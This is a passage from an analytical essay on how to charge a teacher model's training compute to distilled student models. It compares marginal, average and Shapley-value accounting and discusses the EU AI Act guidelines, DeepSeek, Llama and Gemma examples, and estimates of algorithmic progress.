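When a developer releases the teacher, a database can list it as a separate model and count the missing 100 there, but the shortfall remains if the teacher has no entry. Meta's published figures for Llama 4, which Stanford CRFM quotes, give 5 million processor-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick, but no figure for their teacher, Behemoth. At the training speed Meta reported, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 36 million processor-hours, nearly five times the two students' combined total.

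Defenders of the marginal charge can answer that a measure of efficiency does not need to add up to a total. A developer who already has a teacher wants to know how much more compute the next student will take, and including the teacher's training would overstate it. Someone who wants to know how much compute the industry has used can add up training runs, experiments and unreleased models directly. Stanford CRFM's assessment separates these questions, with one item on compute for the final training run and another on compute that includes research and development. Meta reported the same processor-hours for both items and got no credit for either, because the assessment requires figures in FLOP.

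Charging a student only for the compute that teaching adds works for comparing ways to train the student once a teacher exists. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to train the next teacher, because the company has to find the compute for the whole project.

Marginal charges also depend on the order in which a developer trains its students. Suppose the hypothetical developer stores the teacher's outputs and trains two identical students on them, one after the other. The first student's charge is 4.3 and the second's is 1. An analyst who plotted both would see a fourfold gain in efficiency with no change in method. Treating the two as a single batch removes the false gain and gives each a charge of about 2.7, but that figure is an average rather than a marginal charge.

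## The case for charging a share of the teacher's training

An average charge assigns each student a share of the teacher's training compute. Unlike marginal charges, average charges add up to all the compute the developer used, and they don't depend on the order in which it trained the students. They suit an analyst who wants to judge a whole family of models, because the family's total would be too low if the teacher's training were left out and would count that training several times if every student were charged for all of it.

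### Counting everything a developer spends

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier argue for counting teachers' compute in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, written with regulation in mind. Some laws place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute or cost threshold, which gives developers a reason to understate their totals. The paper's first principle is therefore to count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including compute used outside the final training run. This covers curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing, but excludes human labor, day-to-day operations and hardware purchases.

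Casper and colleagues' main example of what a narrow count misses is the "distillation loophole", in which a developer trains a large teacher, distills it into a student and reports only the compute used to train the student. They think an accounting standard that leaves this loophole open may achieve very little.

The worry about gaming applies only partly to measuring progress, since developers have little reason to choose a training method for its effect on an analyst's trend line. But the premise that a student's abilities depend on its teacher's training applies in both settings.

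The paper exempts open resources that a developer obtains for free, because records of how such models and datasets were made are often inconsistent and because anyone can already get the capabilities they provide without effort. Regulators may still want to count a resource if the developer itself released it shortly before starting work on the new model, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, continue training it and report only the second half of the training.

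Under this exemption, a student's total depends on who trained it. A startup that distills the openly available DeepSeek-R1 would count none of R1's training, while DeepSeek would have to count it for its own students. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, DeepSeek would count R1's training but not that of Qwen2.5, the open model it fine-tuned. Epoch AI's database counts Qwen2.5's training but not R1's. The two totals are similar, but the small fine-tuning run is the only compute included in both.

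Outsiders rarely know how much compute was used to train a closed teacher, so Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on context and the market price of compute. If the provider sets its prices high enough to recover its training costs, the developer's payments already include a share of the teacher's training, much like an average charge.

The paper has no rule for dividing a teacher's training compute among several students. Its first principle, taken literally, charges each student for the full amount. The paper suggests that policymakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models rather than single models, but it leaves the details to others. Some double counting is acceptable to a regulator who only wants to know whether a model exceeds a threshold, but not to an analyst comparing the efficiency of models.

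### DeepSeek-V3 and its teacher

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported a widely quoted budget of about $6 million. They write that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling the more powerful R1, and that the project looked far cheaper than it was because the budget left out R1's training.

DeepSeek's papers confirm the distillation but suggest a much smaller omission. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 processor-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle and 5,000 for post-training. The total of 2,788,000 hours costs $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models", but the total includes no training hours for that teacher.

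*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's own training took 147,000 processor-hours and cost $294,000. It started from V3-Base, the pre-trained model that DeepSeek also turned into V3. Suppose V3's teacher also started from V3-Base and took the same 147,000 hours. V3-Base took 2,783,000 hours, including the extension to longer texts, so all of the teacher's training would have taken 2,930,000 hours. Adding this to V3's total gives 5,718,000 hours, or $11.4 million.

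That sum counts V3-Base twice. Counting it once gives a total of 2,935,000 hours, or $5.87 million, only 5% more than DeepSeek's published figure for V3. On these numbers, the teacher was not a large hidden cost.

The 5% is uncertain because DeepSeek does not identify the teacher. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, reports that V3's reasoning examples came from expert models derived from internal variants of R1. If those variants were built on an older base model, that model's compute should be added to the total, and none of it would be counted twice. The 147,000 hours also exclude preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on a different type of processor.

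Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, whereas DeepSeek's processor-hours imply about 4%. Even a fifth would fall well short of doubling V3's total. The larger omission may be the earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, which DeepSeek acknowledges leaving out of the V3 report.

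V3 and R1 also pose a problem of circularity, since each contributed to the other. V3 learned from a model in the R1 series, and R1 learned from some of V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek also had V3 rewrite some of the early reasoning examples for R1. If v and r are the compute used only for V3 and only for R1, and each model carries a full charge for the other, then

V3's total = v + R1's total

R1's total = r + V3's total

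Substituting the second line into the first gives V3's total = v + r + V3's total, which is impossible if v and r are positive amounts of compute.

The loop disappears if the analyst counts training runs instead of named models. A run can draw only on earlier runs, so "R1" in the first line must be an earlier version than the R1 that learned from V3's data. The analyst can list each run once, note which later models drew on it, and divide its compute among them. Denain and Wu likewise counted a base model's training only once in their accounts of company spending when a company released both the base model and a fine-tuned version.

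### Ways to divide a teacher

After listing the runs, an analyst still has to choose how to split a teacher's training compute among its students. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter teacher from the earlier example has two students. The small one has 7 billion parameters and learns from 1 trillion tokens. The large one has 14 billion parameters and learns from 2 trillion tokens, so its own training takes four times as much compute. The teacher also processes 97 trillion tokens for paying customers. The table gives each student's total, including the compute for running the teacher, in multiples of the small student's own training compute.

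| How to divide the teacher's training (100) | Share for the small student | Share for the large student | Small student's total | Large student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally between students | 50 | 50 | 54.3 | 60.7 |
| By the students' own compute | 20 | 80 | 24.3 | 90.7 |
| By tokens the teacher processed for each student | 33.3 | 66.7 | 37.7 | 77.3 |
| By tokens for all uses, including customers | 1 | 2 | 5.3 | 12.7 |

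The small student's total varies tenfold across the rows, although every row is an average charge. An estimate described only as one that "divides the teacher's compute" is therefore close to meaningless without the method of division.

Equal division is simple, but it requires defining what counts as a separate student. A developer who releases ten slightly different versions of one small model could claim ten shares and cut each version's charge to a tenth. Equal division also charges a tiny student as much as a large one.

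Dividing the teacher's training compute in proportion to the students' own compute avoids that. This method multiplies the compute of every student of a given teacher by the same factor, 21 in this example (1 + 100 ÷ 5), before adding the compute used to run the teacher. Because the factor is the same, an analyst can still see which students made better use of their own training. However, if a developer finds a way to train one student with half the compute, that student's share of the teacher's training compute falls and the other students' shares rise, even though their own training hasn't changed.

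A token of generated text carries less information than a full list of probabilities, so tokens are an imperfect unit for a teacher's work, though they seem a natural one. If five students learn from one stored set of outputs, the analyst also has to decide whether to count those tokens once or five times.

Dividing a teacher's training compute among all its uses assigns a share to customer use, which is often the main reason for training a large model. It also makes a student's charge depend on how much its teacher is used for other work. If the teacher has heavy traffic, its students are charged for almost none of its training compute, so the average charge is close to the short-run marginal charge. Meta did not release Llama 4 Behemoth with its students, so they would be charged for nearly all of its training compute unless Meta had other uses for the model.

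For Llama 4, the choice between compute and tokens hardly matters, because Meta's Scout and Maverick use the same number of parameters for each token. Both methods assign Scout about 65% of Behemoth's training compute, or about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Behemoth taught each student on all of that student's training tokens. Equal division would assign Scout 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are several times Scout's own training compute.

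### Charging students for what they save

None of these methods accounts for how much each student needed the teacher, so they sometimes charge a student more compute than it would have taken to train without a teacher. An analyst can avoid this by using each student's stand-alone compute, meaning the compute needed to bring a model of the same size to the same capability without a teacher.

In a hypothetical project, training a teacher takes 6 units of compute, and training each of its three students, A, B and C, takes 1. Running the teacher takes so little compute that it can be ignored. Without the teacher, A would take 8 units, B 4 and C 2, for a total of 14. The teacher and its students together take 9, so the project saves 5 units.

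Equal division charges each student a third of the teacher's training compute, for a total of 3 units per student. That is much less than A would have needed to reach the same ability alone, but C would have needed only 2. Anyone who looked only at C would conclude that distillation had wasted compute, even though adding C to the project took only 1 more unit.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, assigns each student the average amount it adds to the total compute when students join the project one at a time. The amount depends on which students have already joined, so the calculation averages over every possible order.

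The calculation needs the least compute that could train each possible group of models. A alone takes 7 units, because training the teacher and then A (6 + 1) takes less than training A without a teacher (8). B alone takes 4 and C alone takes 2, both without a teacher. A and B together take 8 with a teacher, as do A and C. B and C together take 6 without a teacher, less than the 8 they would take with one. All three together take 9.

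| Order of joining | Cost added by A | Cost added by B | Cost added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Average** | **5** | **2.5** | **1.5** |

When the order is B, C, A, for example, B adds 4, C adds 2 and A adds 3. The averages add up to the full 9, and every student is charged less than it would need on its own. No pair would do better by leaving the project, either. B and C are charged 4 between them and would need 6 on their own.

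The charging method also changes the apparent gain from distillation. A seems to need an eighth of its stand-alone compute when it is charged nothing for the teacher's training, but it needs five-eighths under the Shapley value. That is a gain of 1.6 times, close to the whole project's gain of about 1.56 (14 ÷ 9).

The drawback is that the method needs a cost for every possible group of students, and the number of groups roughly doubles with each additional student. Ten students form 1,023 groups, and twenty form more than a million. A simpler method needs only one stand-alone cost per student. It divides the teacher's compute in proportion to what each student would save if that compute weren't counted. The savings here are 7, 3 and 1, which gives totals of about 4.8, 2.6 and 1.5, not far from the Shapley values.

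Developers rarely measure even that one figure, and the evidence on whether small models can do as well without teachers is mixed. An analyst who had reliable figures for the compute needed to train small models without a teacher might not need to divide up the teacher's compute at all, because plotting those figures over time would directly show how quickly training without a teacher was improving. The Shapley value is more useful for judging a family of models that a developer has already made or is planning.

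### How many students a teacher needs

For a planned family, the average charge gives a simple test of whether the teacher is worth training. Let T be the compute for training the teacher, S the stand-alone cost of one student and k the student's other costs, meaning its own compute plus the compute for running the teacher. With n identical students and equal shares, each student's total is T/n + k. Distillation breaks even when that equals the stand-alone cost:

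T/n + k = S

n = T / (S − k)

Each student saves S − k, and the savings have to add up to T to justify the teacher. In the last example, one student like A is enough, because 6 ÷ (8 − 1) is less than 1. Breaking even would take two students like B or six like C.

For the 70-billion-parameter teacher, T is 100 and k is 4.3. If a student of the same ability would take 10 units of compute to train without a teacher, the developer needs 18 students before distillation saves compute. If it would take 30, four are enough. If it would take less than 4.3, no number of students is enough, because each one uses more compute than it saves. When the stand-alone compute is just above 4.3, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the number of students needed.

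Storing the teacher's outputs lowers the break-even number of students, because all the students then share the 3.3 for its forward passes. With stand-alone compute of 10, the number falls from 18 to 12 (103.3 ÷ 9, rounded up). Other uses of the teacher lower it further. If serving customers justifies 90% of the teacher's training, the students have to cover only the remaining 10, and two students are enough even without stored outputs.

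The formula assumes somebody wants all n students. A developer who needs two small models does not save compute by making eighteen. Likewise, when assessing finished models, an analyst should not treat many near-identical students as proof that a teacher was worth the compute used to train it.

### What the written rules count

Written rules on compute accounting do not divide a teacher model's training compute among its students. The most detailed official rules are the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can be classified as a model "with systemic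 risk", which carries extra duties.

For that threshold, the European Commission generally asks developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but an annex exempts the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation. Before the final version came out, Casper and colleagues had cited the Commission's consultation draft in support of counting teachers' training compute. If they read the draft correctly, the Commission changed its position.

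If generated training text is not public, the developer has to count the forward passes that produced it, including those for text it threw away. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed them all to find those 10. Generated text that is already public is exempt, since developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

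The annex also requires developers to count the compute used to produce any existing parameters they build into a model, for example by starting from them. This rule can conflict with the exemption for teachers, as DistilBERT shows. The exemption would exclude BERT's training compute because BERT was DistilBERT's teacher, but the rule on existing parameters would include it because DistilBERT started with BERT's parameters. DistilBERT is much too small for the threshold to matter, but the conflict could affect whether a larger student built the same way exceeds it.

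The method of distillation could also determine whether a student exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Running Behemoth separately over all of Llama 4 Maverick's training tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that compute counts under the general rule, Maverick's total, including its own training, would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Meta instead reused passes from Behemoth's own training for most of the data. If the exemption for training a parent model covers those passes, Maverick's total stays below the threshold. The annex does not address this case, so both totals depend on interpretation.

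Lawyers have interpreted the guidelines differently. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, states that the compute for a distilled model includes the compute for the original. This seems inconsistent with the annex, which, for models below the systemic-risk category, counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. That would also exclude a teacher's training.

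Industry guidance is similarly lenient towards distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI companies, published a brief on the subject in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the brief's recommendations let a developer train a student on a teacher's outputs without counting the teacher's training compute. Casper and colleagues agree with the Forum on excluding open resources and accepting reasonable estimates.

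A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 took another approach. It set one threshold for new models and a secondary one for further development of models it already covered. Such a rule can cover a derived model without deciding how much of the original model's compute to charge to it.

All these rules were designed for legal thresholds rather than for measuring progress. A threshold has to be workable for companies and hard to evade, and its main purpose is to identify models that deserve scrutiny. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is reasonable for that purpose but trivial compared with the hundredfold difference a teacher can make. Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules do not discourage it. That is a sensible incentive, but exempting the work does not reduce the compute it uses. The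 Commission's decision to exempt teachers is therefore not evidence that they contribute nothing to a student's efficiency.

### Students added later

One objection to an average charge is that nobody knows how many students a teacher will have. The number can grow for years after the teacher's release, and each new student reduces the charge for all the earlier ones. The 7-billion-parameter student's total would be 104.3 as the teacher's only student, 14.3 once there were ten and 5.3 once there were a hundred. If an analyst repeated the calculation every year, an old model would appear to become more efficient even though it hadn't changed.

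The effect also distorts comparisons between years. Older teachers have been available longer and so tend to have more students, which lowers the charge to each. Suppose two teachers took the same compute to train, but the older one has a hundred students and the newer one has two so far. The compute counted for a student of the older teacher is 5.3, and for an identical student of the newer one it is 54.3. The analyst would report that efficiency had become ten times worse, even though the difference arose only because the newer teacher had been available for less time.

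A fixed window removes most of this distortion. For instance, the analyst could count only students released within a year of the teacher and not revise the charges afterwards. The analyst could instead divide by the number of students the developer expected when it committed the compute, as a company spreads the cost of a machine over its expected output. However, expected numbers are rarely public, and developers could exaggerate them.

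Uncertainty about the number of students matters less when the total includes a lot of other compute. DeepSeek made six students from R1, and dividing R1's training compute equally among them gives each a share of about 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than 300 times the compute used to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter student, so if the total includes only these two amounts, it depends almost entirely on the number of students. If the total also includes Qwen2.5's training compute, the R1 share adds only 19%. Outsiders can distill R1 too, and counting their students would move that figure closer to zero. In a case like this, an analyst can give a range without settling the number of students.

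The objection is strongest when a new teacher has only one or two students and training those students took little compute. Each additional student then greatly changes the share charged to each, so a single figure would look more precise than it is.

### Failed and experimental runs

Critics can also object that there is no reason to stop at teachers. Developers also learn from failed runs and small experiments, and a student would not exist in its final form without them. Counting these would raise the totals greatly. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

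At those rates, total research spending was about 10 times the spending on final runs at OpenAI, 4 times at MiniMax and 8 times at Z.ai. These multiples are in money, and those in FLOP are probably smaller because experiments tend to use processors less efficiently. Final runs' share of MiniMax's research spending also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for its Hailuo 02 video model. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models.

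This overhead affects measurements of progress less than its size suggests, because developers run experiments for all kinds of models. If every model's development takes ten times the compute of its final run, the factor of ten cancels out and the halving time stays the same. A charge for a teacher does not cancel out, because it raises only the totals of distilled models.

The cancellation fails if the overhead changes. Suppose the compute for a final run at a given level of ability falls eightfold, but the ratio of total research compute to final-run compute rises from five to ten. Total research compute then falls only fourfold. The overhead could also differ between leaders and followers, since a company that can see what worked for others should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. With three companies and wide margins of error, they drew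 no firm conclusion.

One reason to treat teachers differently from experiments is that a teacher's probabilities or text go directly into the student's training, and an analyst can often trace them to a particular model. An experiment usually affects later models through what researchers learn from it, and those lessons spread across many projects and companies. The European Commission uses this distinction to exempt exploratory research that improves models only through what people learn from it, but it exempts the training of teachers as well.

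Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and those scores directly shape the model, as a teacher's outputs do. Epoch AI notes that a developer may generate millions of answers while building a reward model. An analyst who charges for teachers because their outputs enter the student's training should, for consistency, charge for reward models too. Figures for this extra compute may be hard to find because developers seldom report it separately.

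Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear, such as basic research that a company later uses in a model. They propose that developers give regulators an itemized report listing each activity, its compute and the reason for counting or excluding it. If analysts had such reports, they could apply whichever charge suited their purpose to the same figures. They could still disagree about whether to count a teacher, but they would not have to guess how much compute it took.

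## The case for leaving distilled models out of the sample

Any charge above zero requires a figure for the teacher's compute. An analyst who doesn't have one, or doesn't want to choose between charges, can remove distilled models from the sample and measure progress with the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) took this approach for its main estimate.

Ho and colleagues wanted to know how a model's capability depends on the compute used in its final training run. Distillation distorts that relationship because part of a student's capability comes from compute used in another run. Large amounts of synthetic data can distort it in the same way. They were also mainly interested in frontier models, and they thought many of the distilled models in their data were smaller, less capable versions of frontier models, designed to be cheap to run.

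### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track capability for long, because weak models fail nearly every question and strong ones eventually answer nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts every model on one capability scale, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale's units are arbitrary, so WinoGrande's difficulty is set to zero. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

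The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b

The logarithm is natural. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b covers everything else, mainly better algorithms and data. Compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in a fit to all models at once. Ho and colleagues instead estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 12 models in all. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

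With k fixed, the equation gives a value of b for every model with a compute estimate. Ho and colleagues then took the models that were at the frontier of capability and measured how fast their b rose. The rise was 0.297 a year, which converts into a yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability:

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The central estimate is therefore a sixfold fall each year. The range is wide, from 1 to 50, mostly because the three families give very different values of k.

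Under these equations, a distilled student's b can depend heavily on how much of the teacher's compute is charged to it. The earlier hypothetical student's own training took a hundredth of the teacher's compute. Suppose its capability is 0.2 units lower than the teacher's. With no charge for the teacher's compute, its b is higher than the teacher's by 0.168 × log(100) − 0.2, or 0.57, which looks like almost two years of progress. With a full charge, its b is about 0.2 lower than the teacher's. Leaving the student out avoids having to choose between these results.

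Distilled students can also distort the estimate of k. If the small models in a family are distilled from the largest one, they score better than expected from their own compute, so capability rises less steeply with compute and the estimate of k is too low. The formula divides by k inside an exponential, so a modest error in k can change the estimated rate severalfold.

### Results with distilled models included

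Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis with distilled models in the sample, partly because they doubted that anyone could identify them all. This added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the average k fell slightly to 0.1625. They estimated that b rose by about 0.3 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0 to 0.5, and that the compute needed for a given capability fell about fivefold each year.

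Including distilled models seems to lower the rate from 6 to 5, but the difference may be due only to rounding. Putting the published 0.3 into the formula gives 6.3, while a rate of 5 corresponds to a rise of about 0.26, which also rounds to 0.3.

The table shows the yearly reduction factor when k comes from one family at a time, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Without distilled models | With distilled models |
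|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) | 5 (3–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) | 3 (2–7) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) | 20 (8–40) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | not used | 8 (4–20) |

For a given k, adding distilled models hardly changes the result, probably because these rates depend only on models at the frontier of capability, which students seldom reach. GPT-4o-mini, for example, came out after GPT-4o and has a lower capability (1.66 versus 1.77). It could not affect this trend, however little compute it used and whether or not it had a teacher.

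Including distilled models also makes little difference to the paper's second measure, which follows the models with the highest b at each point in time, although efficient students should have more influence on it. The rates for the three Llama families are 8, 4 and 30 times a year without distilled models and 9, 4 and 30 with them. The central estimate without distilled models is 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40, which is higher than on the first measure.

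Ho and colleagues don't explain this result. Perhaps few of the added models had both a known compute figure and an unusually high b, or perhaps the main sample already contained unidentified students. Distillation may also have affected the beginning and end of the period about equally. A tenfold saving from distillation raises a student's b by 0.39, but if the most efficient models had that advantage throughout, the trend would be higher without being any steeper.

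The paper's tables also list a yearly rise in b for each family. With k from the first Llama family, the rise is 0.30 without distilled models and 0.38 with them. But 0.30 fits the rate for the most capable models and 0.38 fits the rate for the most efficient ones, so the two figures probably don't measure the same thing.

The intervals are too wide to show whether distilled models affect the rate. With distilled models included, a rise in b of 0.0 to 0.5 corresponds to a yearly reduction factor between 1 (no progress) and about 22, which is within the main estimate's range of 1 to 50. Overlapping intervals are also a weak test because the two samples share most of their models and therefore many of the same errors. An interval for the difference between the two rates would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

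Other choices in the same paper change the estimate more than distilled models do. Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of from families, gives 0.22 and lowers the rate at the frontier of capability to 2.7 times a year. Fitting compute and release date together in one regression gives a rate of about 20 times a year. The data have since grown. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method, now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, but more benchmark scores won't show which models had teachers.

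### Students that nobody has identified

An analyst has to identify a student before excluding it, but AI companies often don't disclose whether a model had a teacher. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which may have been a student of GPT-4.5. Its capability is 2.51, well above GPT-4.5's 2.09, and it was among the models that advanced the frontier. An analyst who looked for students only among small, cheap models would have missed it.

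A hidden student matters more at the frontier than below it, because the main estimate depends on the frontier models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that adding a share of GPT-4.5's training would triple o3's compute. Using only o3's own compute would then overstate its b by 0.18, or about seven months of progress.

Google has disclosed more about its Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all of them learned from a teacher during pre-training. For each token, the developers sampled 256 entries from the teacher's list of probabilities, set the rest to zero and rescaled the sample. The report doesn't name this teacher, and it describes the one used in post-training only as "a large IT [instruction-tuned] teacher".

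That is enough information to exclude Gemma 3, but not enough to charge it for a teacher. Without the teacher's size, an analyst can't even work out the compute for the teacher's forward passes. Exclusion has an advantage over the marginal, average and full charges because it requires knowing only whether there was a teacher.

Sometimes it is hard to find out whether a model was distilled at all. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on Google's previous small models, mentions in a single sentence that Gemini 1.5 also used distillation. An analyst deciding whether to exclude a Gemini model could easily miss a remark in a report on Gemma, and the remark doesn't specify which versions of Gemini 1.5 had teachers.

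### Llama 3.1 and the definition of a student

The Llama 3.1 family shows that the answer can also depend on the definition of distillation. Its k of 0.12 is much lower than in the other two Llama families and leads to a rate of about 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of this result but kept the family because, as far as they knew, its smaller models were not distilled, and they had no other strong reason to leave it out.

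Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) suggests that the smaller models did have a teacher, if the term includes a model that generates training text. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter flagship to improve them during post-training. It also found that the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models got significantly better at programming when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. Training the flagship on its own unfiltered output did not help and sometimes made it worse.

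Help from the flagship would raise the small models' scores relative to the flagship's and so lower k. The flagship's pre-training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 50 times as much as the smallest model's. That difference in compute would produce a capability gap of about 0.75 units with a k of 0.19, the average for the two older families, and about 0.48 units with a k of 0.12. Teaching could account for the low k if it raised the smallest model's capability by a little under 0.3 units. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect, and the low k has other possible explanations, such as diminishing returns to compute at the flagship's scale.

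Excluding the family would leave k at about 0.19 and lower the estimated rate from 6 times a year to between 4 and 5. This one borderline decision would change the result at least as much as adding all the known distilled models did.

A definition broad enough to exclude the small Llama models might exclude most recent models as well. Meta writes that models generated most of the family's post-training data. It trained the flagship on text from earlier versions of the same model, after filtering that text by running the code or checking the answers. If learning from an earlier version counts as distillation, the flagship is a student too. Ho and colleagues recognized this problem with synthetic data in general. They thought many recent models had probably trained on some, but they didn't know how much, or what amount should disqualify a model.

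A narrow definition of distillation, limited to training on a teacher's probabilities, is easier to apply. It would exclude Gemma 3 from the sample and keep Llama 3.1. It would also keep the students of DeepSeek-R1 because they learned entirely from generated text, although they are among the clearest examples of distillation.

### The models that exclusion removes

Excluding distilled models removes some of the most efficient models in the data. Gemma 3's largest version trained on 14 trillion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventeenth of the compute for the largest Llama 3.1 model. In early results from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, it rated higher than the Llama model, 1338 to 1269. Votes reflect what people like as well as what a model can do, so the two models may not be equally capable. But a sample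 without Gemma 3 omits an example of how little compute a developer with a good teacher may need.

That example is the kind of evidence an analyst of catch-up progress wants, which is why MIRI's post calls the exclusion unprincipled. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, accepted a related point in a comment under the post, writing that estimates based on pre-training are too low as measures of catch-up progress because they don't account for distillation or post-training.

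The case for excluding distilled models is stronger when the question is how far new methods can push the frontier, because a student's low compute is poor evidence of that. But exclusion also discards evidence of improvements that had nothing to do with the teacher, such as Google's changes to Gemma 3's architecture, training data mix and reinforcement learning. If the developers with the best methods also distill the most, estimates from the remaining models will understate progress.

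Students whose developers don't disclose the distillation push the estimate the other way. They stay in the sample with only their own compute counted, which amounts to a zero charge, while students known to be distilled are excluded. The measured rate therefore keeps some of the upward bias that a zero charge causes, and it will keep more if companies disclose less.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has pointed out that some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very rapid progress. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the two can fully explain the gains. His inference is reasonable if the exclusions worked, but a few unidentified distilled models near the frontier would weaken it considerably.

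An analyst could sort models into three groups: those known to have had a teacher, those whose developers have denied using one, and those for which nobody outside the company knows. Calculating the rate with and without the third group would show how much the result depends on guesses about undisclosed teachers. But the main analysis has only three families for estimating k, so a strict version of this test might leave too few models to calculate a rate.

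## Whether a small model can do as well without a teacher

How much of a teacher's compute to charge to a student depends partly on what the student would have needed without the teacher. If ordinary training could bring a model of the same size to the same ability with twice the student's own compute, the teacher saved relatively little compute, and a small charge is defensible. If ordinary training would take a hundred times as much, or could never produce that ability in such a small model, the student's low compute is possible only because somebody trained the teacher.

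Whether a small model can do as well without a teacher seems to depend on what it is learning to do. Small models can learn to predict web text with almost as little compute without a teacher as with one. The evidence that they need a teacher is stronger for hard mathematics problems.

### Apple's distillation experiments

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. All the text came from the English part of C4, a public collection of web pages, and students and their teachers trained on different parts of it. The researchers judged each model by its loss, or prediction error, on text it had not seen.

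They ran three sets of experiments:

- **Varying the student.** They trained six teachers, with 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using compute well. They distilled each teacher into students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets, so larger students trained on fewer tokens.
- **Varying the teacher.** They fixed the size and training length of four students, with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters. The teachers' budgets were also fixed, at four levels from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, but each budget covered teachers of many sizes. This is how they found that only a teacher's loss matters to the student.
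- **Varying both.** They paired ten teachers with students of five sizes and trained students of each size for at least four different lengths.

For comparison, they fitted a scaling law for ordinary training to 73 models:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

This is the same kind of equation as the one Ho and colleagues used, with an extra exponent γ. The law for distilled students, fitted to 697 results, is longer:

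Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁·L̃ₛ))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A′/Nₛ^α′ + B′/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. Nₛ is the student's parameter count, and Dₛ is the number of tokens it is trained on. L̃ₛ is the loss the student would have had after ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are fitted constants.

In this equation, a student's loss is its teacher's loss plus a gap. The last factor shrinks the gap as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. The factor Lₜ^(−c₀) widens it as the teacher improves. The factor in square brackets is close to 1 when the teacher is much stronger than the student and close to zero when the teacher is weak, so a capable student of a weak teacher ends up near the teacher's loss. Every factor is positive, so the equation cannot reproduce the students that beat their teachers in the experiments. Its predictions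 were otherwise accurate to about 1%.

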